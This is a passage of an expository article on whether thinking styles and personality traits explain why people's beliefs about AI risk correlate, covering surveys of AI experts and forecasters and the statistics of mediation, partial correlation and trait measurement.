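# Testing whether thinking styles and personality explain why beliefs about AI risk go together

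## Why beliefs about AI risk go together, and two explanations

People disagree about how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is likely to be. They also disagree about many separate questions that bear on the danger, such as how soon very capable systems will arrive, whether those systems will have goals of their own, and whether their operators could switch them off. The answers tend to go together. For example, people who think operators could switch the systems off are more likely than others to think that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated, although neither belief strictly implies the other. One proposed explanation is that a general disposition, such as open-mindedness or optimism about technology, pushes several beliefs in the same direction. Researchers can test this by measuring the disposition with questions unrelated to AI, and then calculating how much of the link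 between the beliefs it accounts for.

A *crux* is a question about AI on which a person's overall view of the risk depends. For example, whether an off switch would work is a crux for anyone who would worry much more if they learned it would fail. A *disposition*, or trait, is a fairly stable tendency in how a person thinks or feels that affects their views on many subjects besides AI. A *belief cluster* is a set of answers to different AI questions that correlate across people.

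Two answers correlate across people when knowing someone's answer to one question helps predict their answer to the other. The correlation coefficient, r, measures how much it helps. It runs from 0 (no help) to 1, or to −1 when agreement with one statement goes with disagreement with the other. If r is .25 and a group is split into a higher and a lower half on each question, about 58 people in 100 will fall in the same half both times, compared with 50 by chance. Because r describes the group, it doesn't show whether any one person ever connected the two questions.

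### What AI experts believe together

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for belief clusters among people who work on AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe.) Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people who had either a year of postgraduate experience in machine learning or a peer-reviewed paper. Most had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Field received 111 responses and estimates the response rate at about 10%. Two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme in which Field ran the study. People interested in the subject may well have been more likely to respond.

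Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field used a language model to extract the main objections and counterarguments from 42 interviews with AI experts, then reworded the top nine as the survey's statements. Several of the statements mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defines as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

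| Statement, shortened | Share who agreed | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 |
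| We can always turn off AIs that misbehave | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 |
| Safety work slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 |

Field found two clusters. People in the "controllable tool" cluster think future AIs will have no goals, the risks are overstated and an off switch will be enough, and they would like AGI to arrive sooner. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expect AIs to develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and they think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

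Field drew the clusters as a network, linking two beliefs only if their correlation was at least .25 and p was below .05 (p is the probability of a correlation at least that large arising by chance if no real one existed). With 111 respondents, a correlation of about .19 already gives a p below .05, so the size requirement is the stricter one. Even so, .25 is a weak correlation. Field also included only the statements with the strongest correlations, so the network shows the clustering at its clearest.

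The few safety researchers also have a disproportionate effect on the correlation, because they reject both the off-switch statement and the claim that the risk is overstated far more firmly than everyone else does. That difference alone would produce a correlation of about .15 between the two statements (calculated here from the published means and spreads), even if the answers were unrelated within each group.

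One statement, that some AIs may have a welfare of their own, falls outside the clusters because agreement with it barely correlates with the other beliefs. This is a problem for the view that a broad taste for strange ideas explains the whole pattern, since such a taste should raise agreement with this statement too.

Field attributes the pattern more to knowledge than to temperament. Respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and their own survival) were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated (r = −.23). Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", or methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% trusted the off switch, compared with 41% of the others. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary, and a single survey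 cannot show whether the worry or the vocabulary came first.

Field also gave each respondent one of four short readings, chosen at random, and then asked for the ratings again. The ratings hardly changed, which Field takes as a sign of robust worldviews. But this result leaves the cause of the clusters open, because researchers can't test whether a change in one belief carries over to related beliefs unless they first change one.

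### A disagreement that outlasted eight weeks of argument

A much longer attempt at persuasion had a similar result. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate prediction. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew about AI. All 22 estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse without recovery.

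The median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Several participants attributed their changes to outside events, such as new interest from regulators after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the project. The gap is large partly because the institute picked people for their opposed views, but the fact that it persisted is more informative. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and that each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

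They weighed four hypotheses about the source of the disagreement. Poor engagement or misunderstanding seemed an unlikely cause. Different expectations about events before 2030 explained little. The answer to one of the best near-term questions the participants could devise would close only about 5% of the gap. Long-term expectations differed a great deal. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

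The fourth hypothesis is that the groups' worldviews differ on matters beyond AI. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while skeptics doubted that such arguments were a good guide to the future.

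In its list of questions for later research, the Forecasting Research Institute conjectures that the two groups may differ in personality, with the skeptics more conscientious and the concerned participants higher on openness to experience, the trait of curiosity, imagination and interest in ideas. Such traits would hardly change over eight weeks, which would fit with how little the participants' forecasts changed in that time.

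There is little evidence for the conjecture. The part about conscientiousness is based on work habits that the organisers noticed: skeptics spent longer on each question, met deadlines more often and wrote a lot of email. The part about openness is based on guesses by some early reviewers of the report. Neither comes from a personality test, and Rosenberg and colleagues mention no such test in their description of the project's procedures, which covers forecasts, forum debates, video calls and surveys of opinion. The work habits could also have other explanations. Superforecasters have practised this kind of task, and the organisers gave the skeptics extra reading and extra sessions with experts, which would add to their hours whatever their personality.

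### Reasoning from crux to crux, or one trait behind several

The conjecture about personality is one version of the *shared-disposition account*, on which cruxes correlate because one disposition influences each of them. The main alternative is the *inference account*, on which cruxes correlate because people reason from one to another. If the inference account is right, good evidence about one crux, such as the off switch, should also change people's minds about the others. If a shared disposition explains the correlations, that evidence may change their minds only about the off switch.

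The inference account explains well why Field's statement that future AIs will be tools without goals would go together with the statement that we can always turn them off. Someone who expects a system to have no goals has no reason to expect it to resist being turned off, whereas someone who expects it to pursue goals can argue that it may resist successfully, because almost any goal is easier to reach while the system is running. The first belief doesn't strictly imply the second, since a government might come to depend so heavily on a goalless system that nobody dares to switch it off. But the inference is easy to make, and personality isn't needed to explain it.

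Public statements also fit the inference account. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and supporting premises. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. For instance, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on the present state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

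However, podcast guests are under pressure to give reasons, and the reasons they give for a belief may not be what produced it. Koçak and colleagues raise the same caveat and add that about three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the models had to fill in. Pessimists and optimists may also differ in style, since pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones (5.85 against 5.47 on average). This resembles the concerned forecasters' patience with long arguments, but pessimists on the show may simply have felt they had more to explain.

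The forecasting project provides the best pair of beliefs for the shared-disposition account. Participants estimated the chance of "transformative" economic growth, defined as world output growing by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median estimate was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the skeptics, and the two groups' ranges did not overlap. So across these 22 people, high forecasts of growth went with high forecasts of catastrophe.

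Yet the participants did not agree on how to reason from one to the other. When asked to suppose that the growth happened, ten raised their estimate of catastrophe, eight lowered it and four left it unchanged. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered it, for reasons such as that an economy like that would show people had learned to control powerful AI. If most of the group that expects fast growth takes it as a sign of lower risk, a simple inference from growth to danger cannot explain why the two forecasts go together. A general readiness to expect breaks with the past could raise both. People could also infer growth and danger separately from a third belief, for example about how capable AI will become, in which case inference would still explain the link.

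Both explanations can be true at once, even of the same person. Someone who likes unusual ideas may for that reason take seriously the possibility that machines could have goals, and then infer that people might not be able to switch such machines off. Across many such people, the two beliefs would correlate, partly because of disposition and partly because of reasoning.

The disposition explanation needs evidence from topics other than AI, because a difference that appears only when people discuss AI is not a general disposition. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the concerned group's trust in long theoretical arguments is a difference in worldview only if they also trust such arguments on other questions. Otherwise, it could be special pleading for a conclusion they already favour. Another reader suggested that the concerned group has to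 argue this way in this debate, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen, while the other side can point to the historical record.

To test whether a trait explains the correlation between two AI cruxes, a researcher measures the trait with questions on other topics, such as how people treat evidence against their political views or what they expect of technology in general, and separately records their answers on the cruxes. She then compares people who have the same trait score. If the trait is the only reason the answers correlate, the correlation within such a group should fall to about zero. If the full correlation remains, something else explains it, and inference is an obvious candidate.

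## What the test claims and how it is calculated

Researchers often write that a trait "mediates" the link between two beliefs when it seems to explain why they go together. People use that word for at least three different causal claims, and each implies that a different correlation will vanish, so a researcher has to decide which claim she is testing before she calculates anything.

### Three claims that people call mediation

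For example, crux A could be the belief that operators could always switch off an advanced AI, and crux B the belief that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. The trait could be technology optimism, a general expectation that technology improves life and solves the problems it creates.

The *common-cause claim* is that technology optimism separately makes people more likely to trust the off switch (A) and more likely to think the warnings exaggerated (B), while neither belief affects the other. In this pure form of the shared-disposition account, the trait explains the whole correlation between A and B, so the correlation should disappear when a researcher compares people with the same optimism score.

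The philosopher Hans Reichenbach was the first to state this idea precisely, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*. A common cause "screens off" two events from each other if they are uncorrelated both when the cause is present and when it is absent. A trait score has many possible values instead of two, and a later edition of the entry extends the principle to such causes: the effects should be uncorrelated at every value of the cause. If technology optimism is the common cause, the link between the two cruxes should disappear among enthusiasts and among pessimists, which is stricter than disappearing on average.

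The *chain claim* is that technology optimism makes people trust the off switch (A), and they then infer that the warnings are exaggerated (B). This is a version of the inference account in which the trait only influences where people's reasoning starts. One arrow runs from the trait to A and another from A to B. If the claim is correct, the correlation between the trait and B should vanish once the researcher holds A fixed. Among people who trust the off switch equally, optimists would be no more likely than anyone else to dismiss the warnings. Holding the trait fixed would leave much of the correlation between A and B, because equally optimistic people still disagree about the off switch for other reasons and still draw conclusions from what they think about it.

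The *group claim* is that a trait explains why different kinds of people give different estimates of AI risk. For example, practice at forecasting might make superforecasters wary of long theoretical arguments on any subject, and that wariness might lower their risk estimates. In a causal diagram, one arrow runs from group membership to the trait and another from the trait to the risk estimate. If this path is the only reason membership and risk estimates are correlated, the correlation should vanish once the researcher holds the trait fixed. Superforecasters would then give the same estimates, on average, as other people who are equally wary.

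| Claim | Causal arrows | What to hold fixed | Correlation that should vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | trait → A and trait → B | trait | A with B |
| Chain | trait → A → B | A | trait with B |
| Group | membership → trait → risk estimate | trait | membership with risk estimate |

*Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for applied researchers, defines a mediator as a variable on the causal pathway between an exposure and an outcome. By this definition, the trait is a mediator only in the group claim. In the chain claim, the mediator is crux A. The common-cause claim has no mediator, and the trait is a confounder, a variable that makes two others correlate by influencing both.

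Researchers who cite a study confirming the group claim have not explained why two cruxes go together, because that claim involves only one belief about AI. Wariness of long arguments could account for every superforecaster's low estimate even if beliefs about the off switch and the warnings were linked only because people inferred one from the other.

### Why the causal order has to come from elsewhere

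In the group claim, the trait could easily cause membership rather than the other way around. People earn the title of superforecaster by predicting accurately, and those who were already wary of long arguments may have predicted better. The trait would then be a common cause of membership and low risk estimates. The prediction would be the same, because the correlation between membership and estimates should still vanish among people who are equally wary.

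This is an instance of a general result. *Equivalence of the Mediation, Confounding and Suppression Effect* (MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood, 2000) points out that researchers measure mediation and confounding in the same way, by adding a third variable to an analysis and seeing how much the relationship between the other two changes. The two are statistically identical and can be distinguished only on conceptual grounds. This is because the correlation of the trait with crux A is the same as that of crux A with the trait, so any formula that uses only correlations gives the same answer whatever the direction of causation.

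If the correlation between two cruxes vanishes when technology optimism is held fixed, there are at least three possible explanations. Optimism may influence both cruxes. Or people who become convinced that the off switch works may grow more optimistic about technology, and dismiss the warnings as a result. Or people's view of the warnings may affect their optimism, which then affects their view of the off switch. Most people would find the first explanation more plausible, because a general outlook usually forms long before anyone asks about off switches. But that judgement relies on knowledge about people's lives that isn't in the three correlations.

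Correlations can still rule out some explanations. If a trait is purely a common cause of cruxes A and B, then A and B should be uncorrelated after controlling for the trait. If the trait affects B only through A, then the trait and B should be uncorrelated after controlling for A. Data can refute either explanation. But real cases are more likely to be mixtures, in which a trait affects both cruxes and people also reason from one crux to the other. In a mixture, every pair of variables is directly linked, so no correlation has to be zero, even after controlling for the third variable, and the data can't distinguish between the explanations.

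*Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models’ Markov Equivalence Class* (Cintron and Thoemmes, 2026) counts the models of this mixed kind that fit the same correlations among three variables equally well. Without hidden causes, each of the three links can point in either direction, which makes eight combinations. Two are circles, in which every variable ends up causing itself, and the other six all fit perfectly. If a hidden cause of both variables can replace an arrow, each link has three options, and excluding the two circles leaves 25 models. If a pair can have both an arrow and a hidden cause, the count rises to 109, although 84 of those models contain more unknown strengths than the data can determine.

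The size of the estimated effects doesn't show which model is right either. In an example from Cintron and Thoemmes, variable X correlates .10 with M and .74 with Y, and M correlates .47 with Y. In the model they stipulate as true, X has a strong direct effect on Y and an indirect effect through M of only .04. Reversing the arrow between M and Y produces an indirect effect of .65 from X through Y to M. Both models fit the data perfectly, and choosing the one with the larger indirect effect would select the wrong model. Reviewers of psychology papers sometimes ask for such a reversal and treat the model with the significant indirect effect as more plausible.

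Knowing that the trait comes before both cruxes narrows the 25 models to 12. Technology optimism would meet this condition if researchers measured it before people had formed any views about AI. But only three of those 12 models have arrows from the trait to both cruxes. In the other nine, a hidden cause is responsible for at least one of the trait's correlations.

Random assignment helps far more. Cintron and Thoemmes discuss an experiment by Shuman, Saguy and colleagues (2021), who randomly chose which kind of protest each participant would read about, then asked participants how disruptive the protest seemed and whether they supported concessions. The random choice alone reduces the 109 possibilities to five. Researchers can't randomly assign personalities, so trait research looks more like Cintron and Thoemmes's other example. In it, Ruisch, Anderson and colleagues (2021) measured the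 density of taste-bud structures on people's tongues, their sensitivity to disgust and their political conservatism. They proposed that taste-bud density affects disgust sensitivity, which affects conservatism, but warned readers against a causal interpretation.

Cintron and Thoemmes note that politics could affect even the density measured on the tongue, because only about 40% of the variation is genetic and the rest comes from habits such as smoking and drinking, which could have links to politics. The disgust questionnaire also included items related to sex education, so conservatism could have raised people's disgust scores directly. Cintron and Thoemmes conclude that none of the 109 models can safely be ruled out.

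A survey that asks about a trait and two cruxes on the same day has the same problem. Arguing that the trait came first requires other evidence, such as scores from years earlier or studies of how slowly the trait changes in adults. Even if that evidence is strong, an omitted cause, such as education, could influence both the trait and the cruxes.

### The share of a correlation that one trait accounts for

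A researcher who assumes the common-cause claim can calculate how strongly the cruxes should correlate. She first standardizes each variable by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores spread). A standardized variable has an average of 0, and its square has an average of 1. The correlation between two standardized variables is the average of their product across people.

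Probability estimates usually need to be converted to log-odds, a scale that spreads out small probabilities, before correlations are calculated. On the ordinary scale, an estimate of 20% is 200 times as large as one of 0.1%, so a few high answers can dominate the correlation. The conversion reduces this problem.

Suppose that the trait T affects each crux in a straight line:

A = a × T + e

B = b × T + f

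Here a and b are the strengths of the trait's two effects, while e and f stand for everything else that influences each answer. On the common-cause claim, e and f are unrelated to the trait and to each other. Multiplying the two equations gives

A × B = ab × T² + a × T × f + b × T × e + e × f

The average of the left side is the correlation between the cruxes, r(AB). On the right side, the average of T² is 1, so the first term contributes ab. The other three terms average zero, because each multiplies two unrelated quantities. By the same method, the correlation r(TA) between the trait and crux A turns out to be a, and r(TB) is b. The common-cause claim therefore predicts

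r(AB) = r(TA) × r(TB)

This *product rule* is a special case of a method the geneticist Sewall Wright published in 1921. To find the correlation that a causal diagram implies, he multiplied the strengths of the arrows along each route connecting two variables, then added the results for all the routes. With one common cause, the only route runs from A back to the trait and then to B, so the correlation is the product of those two arrows' strengths.

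Under the product rule, a single trait would need to correlate .50 with both beliefs to produce a correlation of .25, the minimum for a link in Field's network. A trait that correlated .20 with each would produce a correlation of only .04, or 16% of that .25.

The sign of the product also matters. Forecasts of explosive economic growth and of catastrophe were positively correlated in the forecasting project, but technology optimism would plausibly raise the first and lower the second. If its correlations with them were .30 and −.30, the product would be −.09. Holding optimism fixed would then strengthen the positive correlation between the forecasts, which MacKinnon and colleagues call suppression. A trait can therefore be related to both cruxes without explaining why they go together.

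The *explained share* is the part of the correlation that the trait accounts for, divided by the whole:

explained share = r(TA) × r(TB) ÷ r(AB)

The ratio equals 1 if the pure common-cause claim is true. In practice it can be negative, as in the growth example, and it can exceed 1 if the trait predicts a stronger correlation than the researcher observes. It is also unstable when r(AB) is small, because dividing by a number near zero magnifies small errors. When r(AB) is well below .2, reporting the product and r(AB) separately is safer.

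The remainder, r(AB) minus the product, is the average of e × f, which measures how far the other influences on the two answers go together. Dividing the remainder by a correction for spread turns it into the *partial correlation*, the correlation between the cruxes after removing what each shares linearly with the trait:

r(AB, T fixed) = [r(AB) − r(TA) × r(TB)] ÷ √[(1 − r(TA)²) × (1 − r(TB)²)]

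The correction is necessary because people with the same trait score differ less on both cruxes than people in general do. The formula also assumes that the trait's effects follow a straight line. If extreme optimists and pessimists both distrusted the off switch while people in between trusted it, r(TA) could be close to zero and the formula would miss the trait's influence. A researcher can check for this by sorting people into bands by trait score and looking at the answers within each band.

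### A worked example

Suppose that, in a survey, the off-switch belief and the exaggerated-warnings belief correlate at .40, and technology optimism correlates at .50 with the off-switch belief and at .40 with the exaggerated-warnings belief.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Part the trait accounts for | .50 × .40 | .20 |
| Explained share | .20 ÷ .40 | one half |
| Remainder | .40 − .20 | .20 |
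| Partial correlation | .20 ÷ √(.75 × .84) | about .25 |

If the respondents were split into halves on each crux, about 63 in 100 would fall in the same half both times. Among people with the same level of optimism, the figure would be about 58 in 100.

The correlation falls from .40 to .25, a drop of only 37%, although the trait explains 50% of it. This gap between the two percentages comes from the correction for spread, and it can be much larger. If the trait correlated .80 with the off-switch belief and .10 with the other, it would account for .08 of the .40, or a fifth. Yet the partial correlation would be about .54, higher than the original .40. A researcher who wants to know how much the trait explains should therefore report the product rather than rely on the drop in the partial correlation.

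The chain claim makes a different prediction from the same starting point. If optimism affects the exaggerated-warnings belief only by way of the off-switch belief, Wright's method gives

r(TB) = r(TA) × r(AB) = .50 × .40 = .20

The pure common-cause claim requires r(TB) to be .80, since .50 × .80 = .40. The survey found an r(TB) of .40, which fits neither the pure common-cause claim nor the chain. Optimism is more closely related to the exaggerated-warnings belief than it would be under the chain, but not closely enough for a common cause to be the whole explanation.

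Calculating the explained share without also checking r(TB) against the chain's prediction would be a mistake. If the chain were exactly right, with r(TB) at .20, the product would be .50 × .20 = .10 and the explained share would be a quarter, even though the entire correlation between the cruxes came from people reasoning from one to the other. A positive explained share is weak evidence of a common cause. In a pure chain it always equals the square of r(TA), so a trait with a strong effect on the first crux will seem to explain a good deal of the correlation between the cruxes.

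The survey's actual correlations require some mixture, and here models that fit equally well also give estimates of different sizes. The next table shows three mixtures that reproduce .40, .50 and .40 exactly. In each, optimism influences both cruxes, and one other thing links the two cruxes.

| Other link between the cruxes | Strength of that link | Correlation from optimism acting on both | Share of .40 |
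|---|---|---|---|
| People infer that the warnings are exaggerated from trust in the off switch | .27 | .13 | 33% |
| People infer that the off switch works from thinking the warnings exaggerated | .24 | .16 | 40% |
| A hidden cause influences both beliefs | .20 | .20 | 50% |

The estimates differ because a trait that influences one belief also influences any belief people infer from it. If people conclude that the warnings are exaggerated because they trust the off switch, some of the correlation between optimism and the exaggerated-warnings belief exists only because optimists trust the off switch. The product rule counts all of that correlation as direct influence, so it overstates the trait's role as a common cause.

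Standard mediation software compares the slope relating one crux to the other before and after adding the trait to a regression. In this example, it would report the 33% or the 40%, depending on which crux the researcher entered as the outcome. With the exaggerated-warnings belief as the outcome, the slope falls from .40 to .27. All of these figures are correctly calculated, but readers can't interpret "the proportion mediated" unless the paper says which model it assumes. The product rule treats the two cruxes alike, which suits a study with no settled view about which one people think of first.

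### Several traits and many cruxes

If a study measures several traits, adding up their separate products counts any overlap between the traits twice. Suppose need for cognition (the self-reported enjoyment of effortful thinking) and openness to experience each correlate .40 with one crux and .30 with another. Each trait's product is .12, for a total of .24. But if the two traits also correlate .50 with each other, together they account for only .16. The researcher avoids this double counting by using multiple regression to predict each standardized crux from both traits at once. The average product of each person's two predictions is the part of the correlation that the traits jointly account for, and the average product of their two prediction errors is the remainder.

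The number of correlations grows quickly with the number of cruxes, so Field's nine statements form 36 pairs. A trait that influences several cruxes should affect the correlation between every pair of them, and testing only the pair with the most plausible explanation would discard most of the information. The researcher can instead put all the correlations in a table, called a correlation matrix, and compare it with a second table of the correlations that remain after adjusting for the trait.

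The worked example can be extended to a third crux, the belief that some AIs may have welfare that matters. In these invented figures, optimism correlates .50 with trust in the off switch, .40 with the view that warnings are exaggerated, and .30 with the belief about welfare.

| Pair of cruxes | Observed correlation | Product for optimism | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and exaggerated warnings | .40 | .20 | .20 |
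| Off switch and AI welfare | .05 | .15 | −.10 |
| Exaggerated warnings and AI welfare | .00 | .12 | −.12 |

Optimism accounts for half of the one strong correlation, but it also predicts two others that are actually close to zero. Adjusting for optimism lowers the average absolute correlation only from .15 to .14, so it explains almost none of the overall pattern. Anyone defending optimism as the explanation would have to propose an opposing influence that hides the two correlations it predicts. Field's welfare statement raises the same problem for explanations based on a general taste for strange ideas.

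Comparing the sizes of the correlations in the two tables is better than counting the links that remain above a cut-off. With a cut-off like Field's, a drop from .26 to .24 would delete a link even though the correlation had barely changed. Averaging the explained shares of all the pairs also works badly, because the pairs with the weakest correlations produce the most extreme shares. In the invented example, the off-switch and welfare pair has an explained share of 300%.

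These figures all come from a sample, so each needs a margin of error. The usual textbook interval assumes that estimates from repeated samples would follow a bell curve. Preacher and Hayes (2008) note that the product of two estimated effects follows one only in large samples. Methodologists therefore often recommend a *bootstrap*, in which the researcher draws a new sample at random from her own respondents. She returns each person to the pool after drawing them, so some people appear twice and others not at all. She then repeats the entire calculation on the new sample. She does this several thousand times, drawing a new sample each time, and the interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the results.

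She has to resample whole people, so that each person's trait score stays with their answers on the cruxes. She should also calculate the change in the correlation within each new sample. The correlations before and after adjustment come from the same people and tend to rise and fall together, so comparing two separate intervals would misrepresent the change.

In the worked example, a sample of 111 people, the size of Field's, would give an interval of roughly 25% to 75% for the explained share (approximated here from the standard formulas for sampling error). A study of that size could show that optimism explains some of the correlation, but not whether it explains most of it. The interval also does not account for random error in the trait scores, which usually makes the explained share too small unless the researcher corrects for reliability.

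A researcher has many choices in this test, and making them after seeing the data can produce a striking result. Five traits and 36 pairs of cruxes produce 180 explained shares, some of which will look impressive by chance. Selecting the traits that happen to correlate best with the cruxes makes the explained share too high, but selecting the pairs of cruxes with the strongest correlations makes it too low. This is because the calculation divides by the correlation between the two cruxes, which chance has probably inflated in those pairs.

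Fixing the traits and cruxes in advance prevents both. She could, for instance, choose her pairs from Field's published results and then test them on new respondents. In a registered plan, filed publicly before she collects data, she would name the questionnaire for each trait, give the exact wording of the cruxes, and state and justify the causal order she assumes. She would also state the direction in which she expects each trait to shift answers to each crux.

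The plan also needs thresholds, since almost any trait will explain a little. She might call a trait a major explanation only if the whole interval for the explained share lies above one half, and a minor one only if the whole interval lies below one fifth. Any other result would count as inconclusive. The pure common-cause claim needs a separate threshold, because the remainder may fail to differ significantly from zero only because the sample was small. It would be better to require the whole interval for the remainder to lie between, say, −.10 and .10. The exact limits are a matter of judgement, but she has to choose them before she sees her results.

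## Measuring thinking traits without asking about AI

The plan has to name a questionnaire for each trait because psychologists measure the same trait in different ways, and the choice of questionnaire can change the result. A more serious problem is that some questions meant to measure a trait may be partly about AI. Scores on the trait will then correlate with the cruxes even if the trait itself has no effect on them.

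A trait measure also needs good *reliability*, the fraction of the variance in its scores that isn't random error. Most published figures are Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how strongly the answers to a test's questions correlate with one another. Alpha tends to rise with the number of questions, and researchers usually look for .7 or more.

### Four established traits

*Cognitive reflection* is the tendency to check and override a tempting wrong answer. Shane Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test, published in 2005, measures it with short problems. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The score is the number of correct answers.

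Three such problems don't separate people well. In *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020) gave a reworded version to 539 Americans. It had an alpha of .64, and 70% of participants got every problem wrong. In a survey of AI researchers, many might instead get every problem right or remember the answers. Longer versions are not always more reliable. A six-problem version had an alpha of .70 in large American and Canadian samples, but a five-problem version had an alpha of only .57 in *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, a study of who accepts weak arguments.

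Cognitive reflection could raise or lower concern on several cruxes, so the plan should test for an effect in either direction. Some reassuring ideas come to mind quickly, such as that people can just switch an AI off, or that a machine only does what people tell it. Someone who habitually checks first thoughts may find problems with both. But the same person may also reject the robot uprisings seen in films, which come to mind quickly too. People who do well on the cognitive reflection test also tend to be sceptical of paranormal and conspiratorial claims, and some may put warnings of AI catastrophe in the same category.

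John Cacioppo and Richard Petty introduced the scale for *need for cognition*, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, in 1982. Respondents rate how far they agree with items such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun", and the researcher reverses the scores on negative items like this one before averaging. Even short versions are fairly reliable. *The usual suspects*, a study of belief in conspiracy theories, reports an alpha of .72 for five items, and *Thinking Preferences and Conspiracy Belief* reports .82 for a German version with 14 items.

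People who enjoy thinking are more likely to follow a long argument for AI risk to its end, which might raise their concern on several cruxes at once. They are also more likely to read the replies to it, so the direction of the effect is again unclear. The trait may also matter in a way that the explained share doesn't measure. If people who enjoy thinking draw more inferences from one crux to another, the cruxes will correlate more strongly among high scorers than among low scorers. A researcher can check for this difference by calculating the correlation separately in the higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves of her sample, and finding it would support the inference account.

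*Actively open-minded thinking* is the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and to revise it. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) recommends a 13-item scale, revised over 25 years. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 6, with no neutral option. Agreeing that "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness," for example, lowers their score. Stanovich and Toplak estimate the scale's internal consistency (alpha) at .84, from earlier data on 12 of the items.

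In *Generality of individual differences in actively open-minded thinking*, Baron and Streicher (2021) describe open-mindedness as a set of standards for good thinking, and the questionnaires as a test of whether people endorse them. Endorsing a standard is easier than keeping to it. In the first survey by Pennycook and colleagues, only 19% of respondents scored at or below the midpoint of an eight-item scale about changing beliefs in response to evidence. Stanovich and Toplak report that open-mindedness scores predict performance on most tests of rational thinking, but not whether people avoid favouring their own side, even though avoiding this is close to the definition of the trait. Some researchers interpret the evidence differently, and some earlier studies found that high scorers judged arguments for and against their own position more evenly.

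The direction of any effect on the cruxes depends on what evidence people have seen. Open-minded people who began by thinking of AI as an ordinary tool might become more worried, while those who began in a community of worried people might become less so. If both happened, the shifts would cancel out, and the trait would hardly correlate with the cruxes even though it mattered a great deal. Pennycook and colleagues also found that high scorers trust scientists more, but that gives no clear prediction either when scientists disagree about AI.

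A common measure of *openness to experience* is the ten-item openness scale of the Big Five Inventory. People rate from 1 to 5 how well descriptions such as being curious about many different things fit them. The scale's alpha is usually about .8. Researchers who need only part of the trait sometimes take a few items from a longer inventory, which lowers reliability. *The usual suspects* measured unconventionality with four items, including one about being somewhat eccentric, and alpha was .50. Its two questions on inquisitiveness correlated at only .32, which implies a reliability of about .48 for their total (calculated here).

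Openness, or a taste for unusual ideas, could make people more willing to believe that machines might have goals, that growth might explode or that civilisation might end. Field's welfare statement is evidence against openness explaining the whole pattern, though. Openness might also lower concern, since people who like novelty may look forward to powerful AI. The clearest prediction is that more open people will more readily believe in strange possibilities, whether good or bad.

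| Measure | Number of questions | Alpha | Published in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | 3 | .64 | Pennycook and colleagues |
| Cognitive reflection | 5 | .57 | *Susceptibility to poor arguments* |
| Need for cognition | 5 | .72 | *The usual suspects* |
| Need for cognition | 14 | .82 | *Thinking Preferences and Conspiracy Belief* |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 8 | .72 to .87 | Pennycook and colleagues |
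| Actively open-minded thinking | 10 | .66 | *Susceptibility to poor arguments* |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 13 | .84 (estimated) | Stanovich and Toplak |
| Openness (unconventionality only) | 4 | .50 | *The usual suspects* |

Alpha depends on the sample as well as the scale. The same eight open-mindedness items had an alpha of .87 among online workers and .72 in a sample that more closely resembled the American population, so researchers should calculate reliability in their own data instead of copying a published figure.

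### How far the thinking styles overlap

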